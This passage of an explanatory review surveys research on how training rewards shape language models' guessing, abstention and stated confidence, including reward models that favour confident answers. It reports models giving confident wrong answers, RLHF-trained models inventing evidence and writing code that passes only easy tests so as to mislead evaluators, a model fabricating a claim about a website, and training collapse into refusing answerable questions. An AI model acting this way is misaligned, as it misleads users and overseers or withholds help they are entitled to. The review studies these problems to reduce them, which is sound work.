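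The four leading models used their knowledge of the rule less well. Stating a penalty of one point per error raised their scores, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4, and with one exception they abstained more as the penalty grew. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, the score of a program that always replies "I don't know". With stated rules, the consistency check improved every model's score at every penalty. It helped even when errors carried no penalty, because Kalai and colleagues then used it to choose the better of two answers instead of abstaining.

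Other tests found even less response to stated penalties. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 leading models on grade-school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, with penalties of up to 100 points per error. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong, although with a 100-point penalty, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 99%. The type of question may explain the difference, because models might be better at detecting that they lack an obscure fact than that they have made a mistake in a calculation.

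A model could fail these tests because it can't estimate its chance of being right, or because it doesn't use its estimate. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) supports the second explanation. As the penalty rose, models' stated confidence stayed about the same, so they hadn't lost track of their uncertainty, but their scores on two hard benchmarks fell well below zero.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) showed small open models a candidate answer and told them the probability that it was correct, so they didn't have to estimate it. He then stated a threshold and asked them to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.04.

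Moon also found that a high abstention rate can be misleading. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more, but their abstention rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. They were responding to being offered the option to abstain, not to the stakes. His main tests used models with three to eight billion parameters, so larger models may do better.

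*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a more selective response from GPT-5 mini. With a plain prompt, the model answered 97% of a set of questions about little-known facts, and 53% of its answers were wrong. Telling it to say "I don't know" when uncertain reduced the error rate to 22%, but it then withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. Another prompt asked for its confidence, stated payoffs for right answers, errors and abstentions, and listed principles such as truthfulness. With this prompt, the error rate was 36%, and the model withheld only 19% of the answers it would have got right. The simple "I don't know" instruction made Llama-3-8B, an older and smaller model, decline nearly every question.

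Prompts like these change a trained model's behaviour without changing its weights. Stated penalties act as a selection pressure only if developers train models with them or choose models by scores that include them.

### What correctness training does to abstention

The most direct test of the incentive argument is to train copies of one model with different penalties for wrong answers. Mohamadi and colleagues did this with Qwen3-1.7B on puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost a fixed number of points. Only the size of the penalty varied, except that the model with no penalty had slightly different training settings.

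With no penalty, the model almost never abstained, even though the prompt allowed it to, and about 15% of its answers were wrong. With penalties of 1 to 5 points, its error rate fell below 2%. It abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, so it had learned to tell them apart to some extent.

The effect was similar but weaker on harder mathematics problems with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B. Without a penalty, the model got 88.6% right and 11.4% wrong. With a penalty of 1 point, wrong answers fell to 6.25%, while right answers fell only to 87.6%. At 10 points, 2.75% were wrong, but the model declined to answer about a third of the problems. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model on varying penalties stated in the prompt, but it responded to them only weakly. Wu and colleagues had similar trouble teaching a small model to follow a stated threshold, so training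 on stated penalties may not be enough to make a model adapt to them.

Correctness training can also reduce abstention on questions that have no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as one asking for a dog's dose of medicine without giving the dog's weight. The models included Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Fine-tuning on example replies and then on preferences mostly increased abstention, though not on questions with missing details. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks then reduced abstention.

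Kirichenko and colleagues also found that two models tuned for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from. This is weaker evidence about rewards, because developers trained both on examples of another model's reasoning. The two models' reasoning expressed doubt, but they often gave a definite answer anyway, sometimes after inventing the missing information.

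In *AbstentionBench*, the training stages differ in their data as well as their objectives. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained each of four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. Refusals of unanswerable questions fell by more than 80% in some cases. After training, the models refused between 0% and 16% of the questions in three test sets, even though one set contained factual questions rather than mathematical ones. All the training problems had answers, so the models were never rewarded for answering unanswerable questions, but the habit of answering spread to them anyway.

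Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model for replying "I don't know" to those. The three larger models refused 70–99% of the unanswerable test questions, while their accuracy on ordinary problems usually fell by a few percentage points. The smallest model barely changed on the mathematical sets. This method teaches a model to recognise unanswerable questions, but not necessarily to admit when it doesn't know the answer to an answerable one. On those questions "I don't know" still scores zero, so guessing still gives the model a better chance of reward.

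#### Other influences on errors and abstention

The reward alone doesn't determine how often a model abstains. In Moon's tests, at a stated threshold of 75%, versions of OLMo 3 abstained on 48–70% of questions, while versions of Tülu 3 abstained on 5–6%. The released versions of both were trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Earlier training evidently matters too, as we would expect if reinforcement learning mainly makes existing behaviours more or less common.

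Correctness training also reduces errors, because a model that always answers makes fewer of them as it learns more. A search tool can supply facts that were rare in its training text. Kalai and colleagues accept that such improvements work, but point out that some questions, such as those about unlisted birthdays, will remain unanswerable. A user may therefore see fewer false answers but get less warning about the ones that remain.

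### Why confidence rises as well

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tracked the confidence of Qwen3-8B while training it on mathematics problems with a correctness-only reward. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the text of its own solutions, presumably averaged over tokens, since the probability of a whole solution would be far lower. Mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so confidence differed little between answers.

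Accuracy across five sets of competition problems rose from 49% to 60%, but overconfidence also rose, from 0.312 to 0.362 on Ma and colleagues' measure. The measure counts only groups of answers in which confidence exceeds accuracy.

By contrast, the overconfidence of the percentages that the model stated in words fell from 0.426 to 0.363 by the same measure. The model's stated confidence was already around 90% before training, so it had little room to rise, while accuracy improved by 11 percentage points. Tan and colleagues found the same pattern on BigMath. But the stated percentages became worse at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones, with the AUROC falling from 0.61 to 0.53, barely better than chance. This was the main harm for a user who reads the percentages.

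#### Does the reward make certainty optimal?

Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence follows from the structure of this kind of training. For a given question, the expected reward is the total probability of all the solutions that reach the right answer. This sum is linear in the probabilities, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of possible probability distributions, where a single solution has all the probability. There is therefore an optimum at which the model always writes the same correct solution.

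The proof assumes that the model can assign any probabilities, and that the objective neither rewards variety nor penalises moving away from the starting model. The paper's training run also had no such penalty, so the drift might be smaller in runs that include one.

Even under these assumptions, the argument doesn't show that training will end in certainty. According to the appendix to the proof, a model that splits its probability equally between two correct solutions also gets the full reward. A model that is certain becomes overconfident only when its certainty carries over to questions it gets wrong. Ma and colleagues expect this to happen because a small change to a question may alter the right answer while barely changing the model's probabilities.

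There is further reason to expect training to concentrate probability on fewer outputs, because plain gradient ascent changes the probabilities of common outputs faster than those of rare ones. Suppose a model writes one correct solution 50% of the time, another 30% of the time, and errors the remaining 20%. Both correct solutions earn the same reward, but the gap between their probabilities grows as long as the model still makes errors. The incentive to give the best guess every time, which can disturb calibration after tuning, also favors concentration. Together, these effects make confidence likely to rise under a correctness-only reward, but how much it rises depends on the starting model, the questions and the other terms in the objective.

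### When penalties cause too much refusal

Penalising errors to discourage guessing can make a model abstain even on easy questions. In Mohamadi and colleagues' experiment with logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 points made the model abstain on every puzzle. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles after about 80 training steps, but on only about 10% of them by step 300.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can come to refuse even questions it can answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 4.5, and abstaining scores 0, so that answering beats abstaining only when the model is more than 82% likely to be right. Answering then gains an average of 0.45 points on an easy question that the model gets right 90% of the time, and loses an average of 3.4 on a hard one that it gets right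 20% of the time. A model that could treat the two questions separately would answer only the easy one. But if training adjusts a general tendency to answer, the large losses on hard questions outweigh the small gains on easy ones, and the model answers both less often.

Once the model hardly ever answers, it is unlikely to learn to answer again, because gradient ascent changes rare behaviours slowly. In Che and colleagues' analysis, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model weakens by the same factor as the pressure from the reward, so it does little to reverse the change.

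They confirmed the effect in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering a set of easy questions fell from almost 1 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, it still got 94–97% of them right. In a control experiment that differed only in removing the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. A single run with a larger model also collapsed but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

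Che and colleagues also show that a common training algorithm can undo the intended penalty once answers become rare. The algorithm divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. If only one reply in a group contains an answer, this division preserves only the sign of its reward, so losing 4.5 points counts the same as losing 1. The threshold for answering then falls from 82% to 50%, which encourages the guesses that the larger penalty was meant to prevent.

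Rewarding abstention carries a similar risk. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes training search agents with a reward of 0.05 for refusing. Agents that went straight into reinforcement learning ended up refusing 99.9% of the time. Assuming a right answer earns 1, a reward that small should make refusal worthwhile only when the chance of being right is below 5%. An agent that has not yet learned to search well might have a chance that low on many questions, and could stop trying before it improved.

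*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied competition between a safe reply and an attempt that may fail. The safe reply always earns b, while an attempt earns r if it succeeds, which happens with probability p before training. Across experiments in logic, programming and grade-school mathematics, no run collapsed into the safe reply when p × r was greater than b. In the mathematics experiment, the safe reply was "I don't know".

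Below that threshold, the outcome depended on whether the model improved quickly enough. In one logic task, p × r was 5% less than b. Four runs that rewarded only successful attempts came close to collapse but recovered, because the model's success rate rose during training. Four control runs rewarded attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start, and all of them collapsed. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest starting with a large reward for successful attempts and lowering it once the model has improved. On a harder logic task, a model trained this way kept making attempts at a reward level that had largely stopped them when used from the start.

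## What happens when graders prefer answers that sound sure?

A grader has to know the correct answers to reward them, and most requests to a chatbot come without an answer key. Developers therefore also train models on graders' preferences, which can depend on how sure a reply sounds as well as whether it is right. A grader who prefers answers that sound sure adds a bonus for confidence, which moves the best report from p to p + b/(2k) in the earlier example.

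In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The first is what developers want, such as correctness, which they can seldom measure at scale because it would take experts with plenty of time. The second is the judgement of actual raters, who are usually in a hurry and may miss errors. The third is the reward model's score, which is the only one that changes the language model's weights.

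A reward model can learn to favor confident answers from its raters, but it can also learn to do so when the raters have no such preference. Training reduces the loss −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) on each pair of replies, where σ is the logistic function, which converts the difference in scores into the probability that the chosen reply is preferred. The loss falls whenever the chosen reply's score rises relative to the rejected one's, whatever the reason. If hedged replies in the data also tend to be vague or unhelpful, the reward model can reduce its loss by giving lower scores to hedging itself.

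Reinforcement learning can then turn a slight preference among raters into a large change in how often a model hedges. Suppose raters prefer an unhedged reply to an otherwise identical hedged one 55% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.2. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model has weight β, the best policy multiplies the odds of an unhedged reply by e^(0.2/β). With β = 0.05, the factor is about 55. A model that used to hedge half its replies would hedge fewer than 2% of them, even though raters chose the hedged version 45% of the time. Training may stop well before this point, but it still pushes the model toward hedging less.

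### What reward models prefer

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. They paired questions about capital cities with 30 common ways to begin a reply. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's" scored −1.86. By the standard formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings means the plain one would win 99.7% of comparisons. But the openings contained no answers, so the scores don't show how much the reward model would penalize a hedge compared with an error.

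In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on complete replies. They took pairs from RewardBench, a test set that labels one reply in each pair as better, and added a confidence score out of 10 to each reply. Given two copies of the same reply, one with a random score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3, the reward models consistently favoured the more confident copy, whether the reply was good or bad. When the better reply had the low score and the worse reply had the high one, the models chose the worse reply much more often than they did without the scores.

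Leng and colleagues note that preference data seldom include stated confidence scores, so the reward models probably didn't learn to prefer high scores from raters who had compared them. The models may have generalised from raters' reactions to hedges, or from associations learned in pretraining.

Newer reward models have the same problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the OpenAssistant model and the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. It used questions from four test sets covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". A reward model that can recognise the right answer should score a plain right answer highest, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one lowest.

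Overall, all five graders preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones, although one favoured the hedged answers on one test set. Hedging the right answer also made them less likely to choose it over a wrong one, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The published figures imply that the leaderboard's top model chose the right answer about 73% of the time when both answers were plain, but about 46% when the right one was hedged.

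This penalty depended little on whether the reward model could answer the question. On MMLU, the top model preferred the plain version of a right answer to the hedged version 99.7% of the time when it had identified the right answer with no hedges present, and 98.6% when it hadn't.

### Do raters reward confidence?

The most direct data support the claim that raters penalise admissions of uncertainty, but not the claim that they reward fluency and confidence. Many writers blame raters for models' overconfidence, and DeVilling (2025) makes both claims in *The Polite Liar*, a philosophical essay.

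Zhou and colleagues searched four datasets that OpenAssistant used to train its reward model. Hedges were slightly more common in rejected texts than in chosen ones (5.02% compared with 4.47%), and so were emphatic expressions of certainty (2.95% compared with 2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones.

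These are correlations in texts that differed in many ways, so raters may have rejected some hedged texts because they were uninformative. One of the datasets was also synthetic. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hosking and others as evidence that people approve flawed replies when the replies are assertive. That would mean an assertive tone can hide errors, even if raters don't generally like emphatic language.

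Graders' dislike of hedges is enough to encourage bluffing, because people treat plain statements as confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities and only the opening of an AI's reply to each, then asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on nearly 90% of both the plain and the emphatic replies, but chose to look up about 90% of the hedged ones. A model that drops its hedges therefore gets almost as much trust as one that claims to be certain.

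### From the reward model to the tuned model

Models become more assertive after preference training. Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3: a base model, one fine-tuned on example replies, and one also trained with RLHF. When asked to indicate their certainty, the first two used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the third used more emphatic phrases than hedges. Leng and colleagues found a similar change in stated confidence scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Two models' scores varied widely before preference training but were mostly near the top of the scale afterwards.

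Those comparisons can't separate the reward model's preference from everything else that changed in training. Leng and colleagues therefore corrected the reward model and trained with it. They made two copies of every reply, whether chosen or rejected, and gave one copy a high confidence score and the other a low one. They then fine-tuned the reward model with the loss

−ln σ(r_chosen,high − r_chosen,low) − ln σ(r_rejected,low − r_rejected,high)

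This trains the reward model to favor high confidence in good replies and low confidence in bad ones, without an answer key. They used the corrected reward model to train Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. As a control, they trained the same models on the same prompts with the original reward model.

The models trained with the corrected reward model were better calibrated than the controls. Since only the reward model differed, this is good evidence that rewarding confidence causes some of the overconfidence. Compared with ordinary preference training, the correction reduced Llama's calibration error on grade-school mathematics by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7.

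Leng and colleagues' second method leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the confidence statement, scores the rest of the reply as r̂, and compares that with a running average r̄ of recent scores. If s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the final reward is

r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

A reply that scores one point above average gains a point if the model states full confidence and loses a point if it states none. The effects reverse for a reply that scores one point below average.

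This also improved calibration compared with ordinary preference training, but the reward is linear in s. As with the linear rules in the section on reward functions, the model therefore does best by reporting full confidence when its reply's expected score is above average, and zero confidence otherwise. Both of Leng and colleagues' methods also tie confidence to the judgement of the raters or the reward model, so a wrong answer that persuades the grader still gets a higher reward when the model states high confidence.

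#### Removing the penalty for hedges

Fein and colleagues changed the reward model's internal calculations instead. A reward model turns each reply into a long list of numbers, h, and computes the score from it. They averaged these lists separately for hedged and plain versions of the same answers and took the difference, which gives a direction, p, associated with hedging (this p is unrelated to the chance of being right). Before computing the score, they removed the part of h that lies along this direction:

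h_new = h − (p · h)p

where p has length 1. The table shows averages over the four test sets, which give each set equal weight. The second and third columns show how often a hedged wrong answer beat a plain one. The last two show how many percentage points of accuracy the reward model lost when the right answer was hedged.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer wins, before | Hedged wrong answer wins, after | Accuracy lost, before | Accuracy lost, after |
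|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 34% | 46% | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 5% | 60% | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 13% | 64% | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 26% | 70% | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 5% | 60% | 27.1 | 0.8 |

The correction almost eliminated the loss of accuracy, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. It also made the scoring of hedges depend more on whether the reward model had identified the right answer. On MMLU, Skywork Llama 8B now scored a plain right answer above a hedged one 65% of the time when it had identified the right answer, but only 34% when it hadn't.

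The OpenAssistant model, the oldest of the five, penalized hedges the least before the correction, so Zhou and colleagues' findings don't just reflect an outdated reward model.

Removing a direction can also remove useful information. Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to right answers and checked whether the reward models' preference for higher confidence correlated with their ability to answer the question. Removing the directions associated with these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork Qwen 8B. It lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork Llama 8B, though removing them at half strength did no harm. Fein and colleagues didn't train a language model with any of the corrected reward models, so the effect on a model's own hedging is unknown.

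### Persuasion without correctness

A reply can also sound convincing because of the evidence and arguments it gives. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes models better at persuading people than at being right. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. One reward model for this task was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another on general preferences between chatbots' replies. In the second task, the model wrote a program and got a reward if the program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

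The researchers then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the outputs. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the program. Each group judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 problems.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
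|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more of the outputs after training, but correctness hardly improved. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which problems the model could solve don't affect it. Evaluators put in at least as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on the questions and slightly more time on the programs.

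When answering questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their code was harder to read but often passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often.

#### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the training set-up caused much of this effect. The code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, by GPT-4o's estimate. The reward models never saw the passages, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded plausible. When Chandna and colleagues ran the code, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

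They repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage. They also used a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward model's scores increased. When they went back to the shortened passages and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the scores rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it may not fully explain the original result.

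According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that the limited information was part of the design, because human raters often can't read everything either. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human evaluation. They found that the code for the programming task had truncated about a third of the problems, but they didn't test how much this mattered.

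Wen and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, and the size of the effect probably doesn't apply to well-designed training. They are better evidence of what can happen when a grader can't check an answer and the model can't work it out, in which case a better argument is the main way to get a higher score. Once both models had the passage, training improved accuracy instead.

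### Training against a listener who can refuse

A receiver can discourage bluffing by rejecting doubtful claims. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) applied this idea to training. A speaker model wrote ten replies to each of 10,000 trivia questions, and a listener model estimated the probability that it would accept each reply. The researchers hid the answer in each reply and told the listener to ignore what it knew, so that it had to judge how sure the reply sounded. They counted a reply as accepted if this probability was above the median, 0.66.

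They then compared the listener's decision with the correct answer and ranked the possible outcomes:

1. The listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one (equally good).
2. The listener rejects a right answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

They trained the speaker on about 14,000 pairs of replies, using direct preference optimisation to favour the better outcome in each pair.

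Under this ranking, sounding sure is the better choice only when p, the chance that the answer is right, is fairly high. Suppose an accepted right answer and a rejected wrong answer each score 1 point, a rejected right answer scores u, and an accepted wrong answer scores 0. If the listener accepts only replies that sound sure, sounding sure scores p on average and sounding unsure scores pu + (1 − p). Sounding sure is better when p > 1/(2 − u), which is 67% for u = 0.5. The listener can't tell which answers are right, so penalizing bluffing requires the answer key.

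This ranking has the same loophole as scoring calibration alone, because a wrong answer that the listener rejects ranks as high as a right one that it accepts. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that accuracy on the questions the models answered was generally comparable to before, so the models don't seem to have exploited the loophole much.

After training, the listener could separate right answers from wrong ones much better. For Mistral-7B, the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.74, while training on correctness alone raised it only to 0.58. The model also learned to abstain on 25% of questions, up from less than 1%, although the training data contained no abstentions.

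#### The human test

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then showed people Mistral-7B's answers to 100 new questions, from before and after training. They presented the task as a trivia game in which the answers came from a teammate, and left out cases where people already knew the answer.

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged | 79 | 78 |
| Right answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
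| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 7 |

People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones. The improvement is statistically significant, but only five people took part, and the model was small.

The trained model hedged more when it was wrong and gave more detail when it was right. On TruthfulQA, which it had not trained on, the share of replies rated truthful rose from 27% to 55%, while the share rated informative fell from 99% to 90%. Its confident replies could also be rude, such as one that added "Duh" after correctly dating the attack on Pearl Harbor to December.

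### How people respond to hedges

A simulated listener can reject thousands of replies during training, but real users often have little information for judging a reply. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied this with recordings of a puzzle task. A person described a puzzle piece, and GPT-4.1 chose one from a set that the person couldn't see. The researchers showed 210 people these exchanges and asked whether they would accept the AI's move or respond differently, such as by undoing it or asking for an explanation.

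Each participant saw one of five versions. The first contained the AI's original message, and the second also showed the board. The other three added an exact description of the chosen piece, and two of these also included hedges. In one, the researchers used the answer key to hedge about half of the wrong moves. In the other, they added hedges where GPT-4.1's own probabilities indicated uncertainty.

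| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% |
| Description, hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and visible board | 65% | 30% |

With only the original message, participants couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. Accurate hedges helped them about as much as seeing the board. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty did not help significantly more than the message alone. Of these hedges, 69% fell on wrong moves, but about 64% of all moves in the study were wrong, so the hedges were hardly better targeted than random ones. When such a hedge fell on a right move, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%. Participants judged recordings and could not ask the AI anything, so people in a live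 exchange might respond differently.

More detailed signals of uncertainty may not help either. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, a large experiment from 2026, compared uncertainty shown for individual tokens, for relations, and for the whole output. It reports that token-level signals made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting errors. Signals about relations didn't increase agreement, but people who saw them followed fewer links and did fewer web searches. They may have used the AI's account of its uncertainty as a substitute for checking.

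A hedge also helps only if the user can act on it usefully. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Zhang and others in which people accepted an AI's recommendations more often when its confidence was high, but didn't make better decisions. People also struggled with the cases in which the AI had low confidence, so rejecting its advice didn't help.

#### When people find out that they were misled

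Zhou and colleagues tested what people learn from feedback in a 50-round game about capital cities. Players gained a point for relying on an AI's right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for choosing to look up the answer instead. They saw the result after each round. Three groups of 25 played with AIs that expressed confidence differently.

In one group, the AI was always emphatic when right and hedged when wrong. Players soon learned to use these signals and made the right choice 97% of the time. In the second group, the AI gave five emphatic wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and then behaved like the first AI. These players made the right choice 76% of the time in the early rounds and only 86% later, although the signals had become completely reliable. The third group's AI hedged five right answers in the early rounds. Its players started worse, at 66%,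 but recovered to 98%.

Overclaiming therefore did more lasting damage than underclaiming. It also made players more likely to rely on hedged answers. The second group relied on 9% of them, compared with 3% in the earlier test without feedback, although every hedged answer was wrong. The participants were all in the United States and the questions were in English, but *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports overreliance in other languages too.

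This kind of distrust could deter bluffing if it lowered the model's reward. But unlike most users, the players in the game learned immediately whether each answer was right. Someone who asks a chatbot for the capital of Vanuatu and gets a confident wrong answer may never find out, and would then have no reason to trust the next answer less.

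## Does rewarding calibrated confidence directly work?

Training a model to state calibrated confidence works well on questions like the ones it trained on, and much less well on unfamiliar ones. The grader needs the correct answers to score both the model's answer and its stated confidence. The best-known method is reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which Damani and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026. It uses the correctness-plus-Brier reward, which gives a reply 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the square of the gap between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong).

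### One training step

In RLCR, each reply has four parts: reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, and a confidence from 0 to 1. A separate format reward teaches the model to include all four in order. Damani and colleagues had the model write 32 replies to each question, but four invented replies are enough to show the calculation.

| Reply | Stated confidence | Correct? | Reward | Reward minus group average |
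|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | yes | 0.99 | +0.78 |
| 2 | 50% | yes | 0.75 | +0.54 |
| 3 | 90% | no | −0.81 | −1.02 |
| 4 | 30% | no | −0.09 | −0.30 |

The update makes the first two replies more probable and the last two less probable. The third is penalized most because it was wrong and very confident. The fourth is also penalized, even though low confidence was appropriate for its wrong answer, because other replies to the same question were right. If all four answers had been wrong, the 30% reply would have scored above the average and become more probable. A reward for correctness alone would have produced no learning from such a group.

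Over thousands of questions, the model can learn that certain kinds of answers, such as those it gives when a key passage is missing, receive more reward when it states low confidence. It can learn this without being told its chance of being right.

### Results on familiar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA-Modified, which leaves out some of the passages needed to answer. They tested it on ordinary HotpotQA questions, which include both needed passages, and on six tests it wasn't trained on, covering factual knowledge, science, mathematics and common sense.

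| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar ECE | Unfamiliar AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

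RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, and the small difference in accuracy is well within the margin of error. The correctness-only model stated a confidence of 85–100% on every test, so its confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The classifier in the third row is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. It did almost as well as RLCR on HotpotQA but generalized less well to unfamiliar questions.

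Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the instruction to analyse the answer. When Damani and colleagues asked the model rewarded only for correctness for the same kind of analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE was still 0.09, and its replies were less than half as long.

Compared with correctness-only training, the same training reduced ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 in OLMo-2-7B and from 0.36 to 0.23 in Qwen3-8B. But AUROC on HotpotQA reached only 0.58 in both, so these models mostly learned to state lower confidence overall and little about which of their answers were wrong.

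The reward depends on the confidence number but not on the reasons given for it. One test question asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The correctness-only model gave a wrong name with 100% confidence, while the RLCR model gave a different wrong name with 25% confidence, which is a much more useful signal. But the RLCR model's analysis included the claim that the society's website didn't name the winner, although the model had no access to any website.

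### How much error remains on unfamiliar questions

MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, a news article from the researchers' own university, reports that RLCR reduced calibration error by up to 90%, which matches the HotpotQA result. On the unfamiliar tests, RLCR removed only about half of the error on average, and the results varied widely.

| Unfamiliar test | RLCR accuracy | RLCR ECE | RLCR AUROC | Correctness-only ECE |
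|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 61% | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 42% | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45% | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 86% | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12% | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

The two largest errors are in opposite directions. A model that gets 12% of SimpleQA right can't be underconfident by much, so most of its error there must be overconfidence. By the same reasoning, most of its error on CommonsenseQA must be underconfidence. The model was right on 44% of questions like those in its training data, and it apparently didn't adjust its confidence enough for tests that were much harder or easier. The correctness-only model did better on CommonsenseQA only because it always reports near-certainty and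 happened to be right about 90% of the time.

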